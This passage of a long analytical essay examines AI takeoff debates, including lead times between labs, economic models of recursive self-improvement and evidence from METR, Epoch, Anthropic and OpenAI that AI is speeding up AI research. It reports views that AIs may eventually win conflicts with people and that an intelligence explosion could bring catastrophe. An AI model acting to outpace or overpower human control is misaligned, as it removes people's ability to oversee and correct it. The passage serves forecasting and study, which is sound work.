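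Yudkowsky could still answer that language models are not the systems that will take off. A later method might learn from far less data, as children do, and need far fewer chips. A small team could then run it before anyone else noticed. The close competition between today's developers is weak evidence of who would find such a method or how long they could keep it to themselves.

### How long leads last

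The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year, but later leaders have been overtaken sooner. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index with a score of 154, three points above the best OpenAI model. Epoch estimates recent progress at about 15 points a year, so Google's lead was equal to roughly ten weeks of progress. By September 2026, OpenAI was ahead again, with a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

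Epoch also estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the two estimates should be similar, and the difference between them shows how rough they are. Both support Hanson's view that ideas spread quickly. However, test scores may understate the gap, because developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests more easily than they can make it equally useful.

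Secrecy hasn't always prevented copying. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept its training method secret and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar results on many tests. DeepSeek's researchers had to work out a method themselves, but they already knew from o1 that one existed.

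These figures depend on release dates, which may not show when a laboratory first had a system. If each company uses its system internally before releasing it,

true lead = gap between releases + leader's internal period − follower's internal period

Suppose the public gap between two companies' models is three months, but the leader used its model internally for six months before release and the follower for one. The true lead is then eight months. If both companies hold their models back for equally long, the public gap equals the true lead.

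Keeping the best system internal would also make it harder to copy. Competitors could not study its answers, train their own models on them or learn from a launch that a new approach works. Ideas would still spread as researchers changed jobs and talked to one another, but followers that rely on the leader's public models would fall further behind.

Hanson argues that a secretive project loses revenue by isolating itself. An AI company would lose less than UberTool, because it can sell an older model while using the newest one for its own research. It might do this for commercial reasons, or because it considered the newest model unsafe to release, and outsiders could not easily tell how far ahead it was. The public record is therefore good evidence that leads have been short while companies release models frequently, but it can't show that leads would stay short if companies held their newest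 models back.

In Tom Davidson's model, a seven-month lead is a small part of the three years in which AI takes over the remaining human jobs, but more than half of the final year before AI is significantly superhuman. Two companies could therefore compete closely for years and still be far apart in ability near the end, even if the takeoff is not sudden.

### Hanson's recent statements

The success of language models does not seem to have changed Hanson's general outlook. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson (2026) wrote that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. He thinks most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI might only bring sooner. He expects wages to fall below what people need to live on once AI can do almost all human work, and advises people to insure against losing their jobs. He also expects AIs to win conflicts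 with people eventually, much as earlier generations lost out to their descendants. He does not return to the question of one project against many in the essay.

In July 2024 Hanson debated the podcast host Liron Shapira, who revisited the 2008 arguments in light of newer AI. Shapira put the probability of doom at around 50%, and Hanson below 1%. Part of that gap may come from the two men defining doom differently, since Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants and sees their rise as continuing an old pattern.

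Hanson's timeline is also much longer than those of most AI companies. He said that a machine probably wouldn't match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain until 2150, and that economic growth would then become "astronomical". His argument about diffusion doesn't imply a late date, because human-level AI could arrive within a few years and still spread across the whole economy.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson's view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. The transformer is a reasonable candidate for such an innovation, though much of the later progress came from years of adding data and computing. A company that stayed years ahead of well-funded rivals because of one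 private discovery would be much stronger evidence against his view, since it would show that the discovery was large and had not leaked.

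## Economic models of automated research

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about feedback loops largely through analogies. Economists have used models to try to work out how strong the loops are, which depends on a few quantities that researchers can in principle measure. Hanson wrote one of the earliest of these models.

### Machines as workers

Hanson (1998) wrote in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that steady growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more" if machines could replace human labour. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson explains that machines make workers more productive in the jobs they keep, but also take over other jobs. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages may fall as fast as computer prices.

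Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarize his result. Output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and afterwards by roughly the rate at which computing improves, which was 40% a year in his figures. A simplified version shows where the jump comes from:

growth of output = m × p / f

Here m is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, and f is the share that goes to things investment can't multiply, mainly human workers and land. The rest goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings. Computing per dollar grows at rate p, people spend a constant fraction of output on computers, and nothing else improves. If p is 40%, m is 5% and f is 65%, output grows by about 3% a year. If machines take over enough work to bring m and f to 35% each, output grows by 40% a year.

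At that rate output doubles about every two years, far slower than the doubling in weeks that Hanson inferred from earlier growth modes. For output to double every two weeks in the simplified version, f would have to fall to about 1.5%, or computing would have to improve much faster than it did when he wrote.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also considered where the investment would come from. In today's slow growth mode, people's impatience sets the rate of return, because they stop investing when they would rather spend. In a fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

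### When AI does all the research

Hanson's model takes the rate at which computers improve as given, whereas in later models AI drives the improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this recursive self-improvement as a workforce of AI researchers that keeps enlarging itself. Whether this process speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

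Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when E doubles. In suitable units,

A = E^r, which gives dA/dt = r · R · A^(1 − 1/r)

where R is research effort per year. With r = 1.3, doubling cumulative effort makes software about 2.5 times as efficient, and with r = 0.7 about 1.6 times.

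Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. That ratio is 0.85 when r is 1.3 and 1.35 when r is 0.7. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months, an arbitrary choice.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
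|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.2 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 8.7 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 7.4 months | 12 months | 29.3 months |
| Fifth | 6.3 months | 12 months | 39.4 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

With r = 1.3, the intervals add up to 6.8 years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. With r = 0.7, efficiency keeps growing without limit, but ever more slowly. Both calculations hold the chips and r fixed. They also assume that AI can do every research task, that people contribute nothing, and that AI researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work.

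### Estimates of the returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, was falling across industries, products and firms. For example, each doubling of chip density came to need 18 times as much research.

Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled between 21 and 22 times, while the research workforce doubled a little more than four times. The ratio gives an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of only 0.32 from the same study. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the extra research effort brought much larger gains in chips than in the economy.

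Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same comparison of growth rates to AI software. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. In that case, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers. AI companies also use huge amounts of computing for experiments, which may account for part of the progress credited to researchers.

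In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which puts r at the boundary value of 1. They also collect other estimates of software progress, which would give quite different values of r if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
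|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of AI development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because effort can reasonably be measured by staff or by chips. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.6 when effort is measured by a staff that doubles annually, which implies acceleration, but about 0.9 when it is measured by chips, which implies slowdown.

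### Tasks and experiments that restrain the loop

Few AI systems can do a whole research project unaided, and the remaining tasks may determine how fast research proceeds. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presents the model that most later work builds on. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that automating research could cause a singularity under some conditions, but that growth could also stay limited when nearly everything is automated, because of what economists call a Baumol effect, in which essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the rest.

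How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on computing for experiments, and thinking increases 100-fold while computing stays the same. If the two can replace each other perfectly, research effort rises about 50-fold. If each keeps a constant half share of research costs, it rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between them is ½, which means that neither can easily replace the other, research effort less than doubles, however much thinking increases.

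In the middle case, the returns to research (r) have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate. With r = 1.3, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. This estimate indicates how heavily research relies on experiments, but not how well more thinking could reduce the need for them. The one study they cite that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

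Training may also need more computing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones, so new algorithms might produce smaller and smaller gains if computing stopped growing. They add that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because computing was growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for other methods.

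Having more AI researchers may not make up for a lack of ability either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per unit of computing on those tasks. The usual models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper rejects this as implausible. If the two are separate, faster software would increase AI's output on the tasks it can already do without increasing the share of tasks it can do.

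Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also notes that some research can't be done in parallel. If doubling the number of researchers working at the same time raises output only 1.4-fold, while past growth rates still give r = 1.3, the loop accelerates but reaches infinity after 13 years instead of 6.8.

An acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the program's total computing time is the sum of the time each part takes, progress stalls once the improved part takes almost none. Some parts can also improve only a little. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand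 dollars of spending per run, while the returns to paying human researchers fell much more slowly.

### A test with current figures

To judge whether today's loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues add a link that the simple model leaves out. More efficient software raises AI capability, and more capable AI contributes more to research. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. With u as the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, progress accelerates without any growth in computing or staff if

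r × u × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from data on how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more chips. At that rate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, u has to exceed 0.15, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. At that threshold, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

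Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point, well below the threshold. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by less than 50%, and the next doubling takes about 35% longer, almost the same as in the column for r = 0.7.

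Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A true gain of twofold would give 4% per point. But the conclusion also depends on r. If r were 2.1, the value implied by the highest estimate of software progress, 9% per point would be slightly more than enough. The gain from the latest point may also be higher than the 16-point average, because each new model seems to help researchers more than the last. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's coauthors write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

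The calculation addresses only whether the loop could keep accelerating by itself. Even if it could not, AI research could speed up for years while companies add chips and staff. Progress might also accelerate only in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

### Feedback through the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of acceleration in national statistics. If computers easily replace workers, cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income and speed up productivity growth. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, as predicted, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels the theory requires.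 These results are evidence against claims that a general acceleration has already begun, but they are much less useful for ruling out one that starts in a single small sector, as in Hanson's account.

Erdil and Besiroglu start instead from AI that can flexibly replace workers. They call growth explosive if a year's world output is more than 30% above any earlier year's. In their main model, output depends on technology and on capital, which now includes AI workers. If b is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital, growth accelerates when

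b + r > 1

With r at 0.32, b only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If land and other fixed resources earned a tenth of income, b would be about 0.9. So an economy can accelerate even when returns are so low that research alone would slow down, because people invest the extra output in more machines.

A second model leaves out new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware able to match the calculations of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, investing a fifth of output would be enough for the economy to grow 30% a year. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's calculations is ten times theirs, which would raise the hardware cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to invest all of its output until chips became cheaper.

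"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It considers regulation a serious obstacle, along with shortages of land, energy and other inputs that take time to expand. To prevent explosive growth, regulation would probably need lasting worldwide coordination. The paper also argues that many objections don't estimate the size of the effect they describe, which matters because a shortage may well limit growth without keeping it below 30% a year.

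Trammell and Korinek review these models and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. This supports Hanson's mechanism, in which machines can be built as fast as the economy needs workers, more than it supports an explosion confined to research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. For example, suppose that the same AI workforce improves both software and chips, each with r = 0.7, and grows in proportion to both. When cumulative effort doubles, software and chips each become 1.6 times as good, so the workforce becomes about 2.6 times as large. The returns add up to 1.4, so the loop accelerates, although it would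 not if only software or only chips improved.

In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but that is difficult because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

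| Model | What AI does | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Most jobs | Computing improves at a constant rate | Growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year |
| Nordhaus | Replaces labour gradually | Acceleration appears in national statistics | Most tests negative |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all jobs | AI replaces people flexibly | Even odds of explosive growth by 2100 |
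| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% of other research | Fields and output reinforce one another | Infinite growth within six years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of AI research | r is 1, computing and staff fixed | Loop too weak so far |

The last two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues simulate what happens after AI has automated software research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop when people still do much of that research.

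### Values for Bostrom, Hanson and Modis

Bostrom's recalcitrance is another way of writing r. When AI does all the research, r = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is his exponent, so r is 1 when recalcitrance is constant. In his example where capacity becomes infinite within 18 months, ρ is −1 and r is infinite. This assumes that a given percentage improvement never becomes harder to find, which is a stronger assumption than any of these estimates supports.

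Bostrom's conclusion requires much less than that. With r = 1.3 and a first doubling in three months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 16 months. Even with r = 0.7, it takes four and a half years if the first doubling takes one month. His conclusion therefore requires either returns well above 1 or a very fast start, and in both cases there must be few tasks that AI can't do. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might also fall short of superintelligence if it only produced more researchers of the same quality.

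Hanson's expectations are consistent with low returns inside any single project, strong dependence on inputs from outside it, and a value of b + r above 1 for the whole economy. But growth keeps accelerating when the sum is above 1 and slows when it is below, so to reach a new growth mode with a steady rate, the sum would have to rise above 1 during the change and then settle at exactly 1. His early model avoids this problem by assuming that computing improves at a fixed rate.

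For Modis, r has to fall as AI approaches its ceiling. If AI does all the research and its efficiency follows a logistic curve, the returns at each moment are

r = 1 − p

where p is the share of the ceiling already reached. They start at 1, fall to a half at the midpoint and approach zero at the top. An r of 0.7 would mean that software had already reached 30% of its ceiling and could improve only about another threefold. The central value used by Cunningham and colleagues, r = 1, would put software at the very bottom of such a curve, where it looks exponential. A reliable estimate above 1 would rule the curve out for the present, but returns could still fall later.

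## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Kurzweil's view implies that researchers should see gains stay exponential as machines approach human level, with a rate that changes only slowly. Bostrom's theory implies that the rate should keep rising as AI systems take over the work of improving themselves. Hanson would expect the speed-up to spread from AI into output across the economy, and Modis would expect the rate to fall.

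The share of research that AI does can't settle the matter, because more automation need not mean faster progress. Suppose AI does 26% of a laboratory's work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project then takes 74% as long as before, so progress is only about 1.35 times as fast. Faster progress also need not keep accelerating. A laboratory could double its speed once by adopting better tools, then stay at that speed for years.

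### Task lengths

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They assumed that a system's chance of success, P, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

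Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a quarter of h.

METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3.5 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

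METR's warning about values above 16 hours follows from how it estimates them. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a system completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so results on a handful of long tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Replacing the tasks would take a lot of specialist work, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

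The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading systems crossed the easy stretch between about 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling since then probably represents more progress than a doubling before.

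In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that the models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher needs such abilities to work without supervision, but we can learn little about them from a time horizon based on programs with checkable answers.

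### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to run out of tasks, because it combines many tests and Epoch can add harder ones. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the rate has hardly changed. Epoch estimated it at about 15 points a year using data to the end of 2025, and at 14 using data to September 2026.

Steady growth on this scale represents exponential growth in ability. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the systems METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's recent measurements.

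Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three separate measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by trial and error on huge numbers of problems. Epoch did not find the same acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before the first models that reason at length. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

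A single speed-up in 2024, followed by steady growth, looks more like a gain from a new training method than the start of Bostrom's feedback loop. It fits Kurzweil's expectations reasonably well and shows no sign of the slowdown that Modis would expect. But Epoch relies mainly on released models, and a feedback loop should appear first in the models companies use internally.

### Inside Anthropic

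Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the company's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this as one of several methods that give similar dates. The methods don't all measure the same thing, though, and the share of research led by Claude, even at 100%, wouldn't show how fast the models were improving.

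In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure of this in a confidential version, where its central estimate was only slightly below a twofold speedup and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's main indicators.

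METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with unusually good access to data. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

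The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that if only public models are counted, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

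Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and that including every developer's models lowered the factor to 1.4. One explanation METR considered is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders.

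If an index that usually rises 14 points a year rose 28 points one year, and the doubling was real, very different futures would still be possible.

| What happened | Total gain after one year | Total gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 28 | 42 |
| The rate doubled once | 28 | 56 |
| The rate doubles every year | 28 | 84 |

Bostrom's theory requires something like the last row. METR has only about a year of data since the change, so it can't yet distinguish the three with any confidence.

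METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace and other causes add 0.2. It thinks those other causes had more influence in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but both findings could be correct if the extra money went into experiments, staff or the use of AI agents instead of larger training runs.

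Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. If the employees are even roughly right, progress is not limited by most of the work they now do faster.

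METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further gains within a year, but its view changed several times during the study. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

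Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but depends on it for access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear fast. However, its August statement erred toward making it look slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

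### Research tasks at OpenAI and elsewhere

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

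Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had given them much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

A November sequel by OpenAI gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from METR's formula, using task lengths of about three hours and six hours for the two groups.

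| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The estimates for short tasks are the least certain because they extend the formula well below two hours, where the data start. The tasks also changed over the period, perhaps because researchers delegate different work as the models improve.

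The agents did best at monitoring training runs, which mostly involves watching and reporting. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports a 79% success rate for this work but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

Agents' share of the work at OpenAI has grown much faster than the pace of progress. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, about eleven times the half day they did earlier in the year. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, only slightly above Epoch's 14. However, models already released can't reflect much of the work that agents did in the autumn.

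OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7, far less than the polls at Anthropic suggest. iXBT adds that researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on initial training had developed ideas with an agent.

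Independent tests of whole research projects are rare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model did about as badly on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but the pattern matches METR's finding about judgement and OpenAI's about ideas. Current systems are far better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether it has worked.

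### Whether an intelligence explosion has begun

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He defines it as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. By that definition it has clearly begun, since AI already does a large part of the work. The Indian Express uses the term for a system that designs its own successor without human involvement, and no company claims to have one. Neither definition requires progress to keep accelerating, as an intelligence explosion would.

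In an essay that month, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", Naam replied that the Epoch index was on its existing trend and that success on real research tasks at OpenAI had been flat. The November data make the second point out of date, at least for tasks of several hours. Naam now argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than test-based forecasts imply. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating from the index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

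Part of that gap comes from how METR measures time. It measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also matters, since progress at OpenAI looks much faster at 50%. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if a researcher can run many copies and quickly recognise a good result, but much less so when checking takes as long as doing the work.

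A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academic researchers. The mid-2028 date depends on whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to projects where nobody can say in advance what success looks like.

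METR's report changed many forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wants far more concrete evidence. Paul Christiano, who has long expected AI to improve continuously rather than in one leap, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones calls the most immediate of these fears outliers, and a sceptic it quotes thinks the report is "missing too much".

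According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates lead to very large differences in dates. This sensitivity is a reason both to take 2027 seriously and not to rely on it, since the estimated speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

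### Output and productivity

There is much weaker evidence that people outside the laboratories are producing more, as they should be if AI were already speeding up the economy in Hanson's sense. In findings published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

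The same problem complicates estimates inside the laboratories. Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon paper, has tried to estimate how much research speeds up when researchers produce more code, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if writing code took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. If the amount of code rises much more than that, they must be using it differently, perhaps for experiments that were not worth the time before. Those experiments have some value, but less than the ones researchers would have run anyway.

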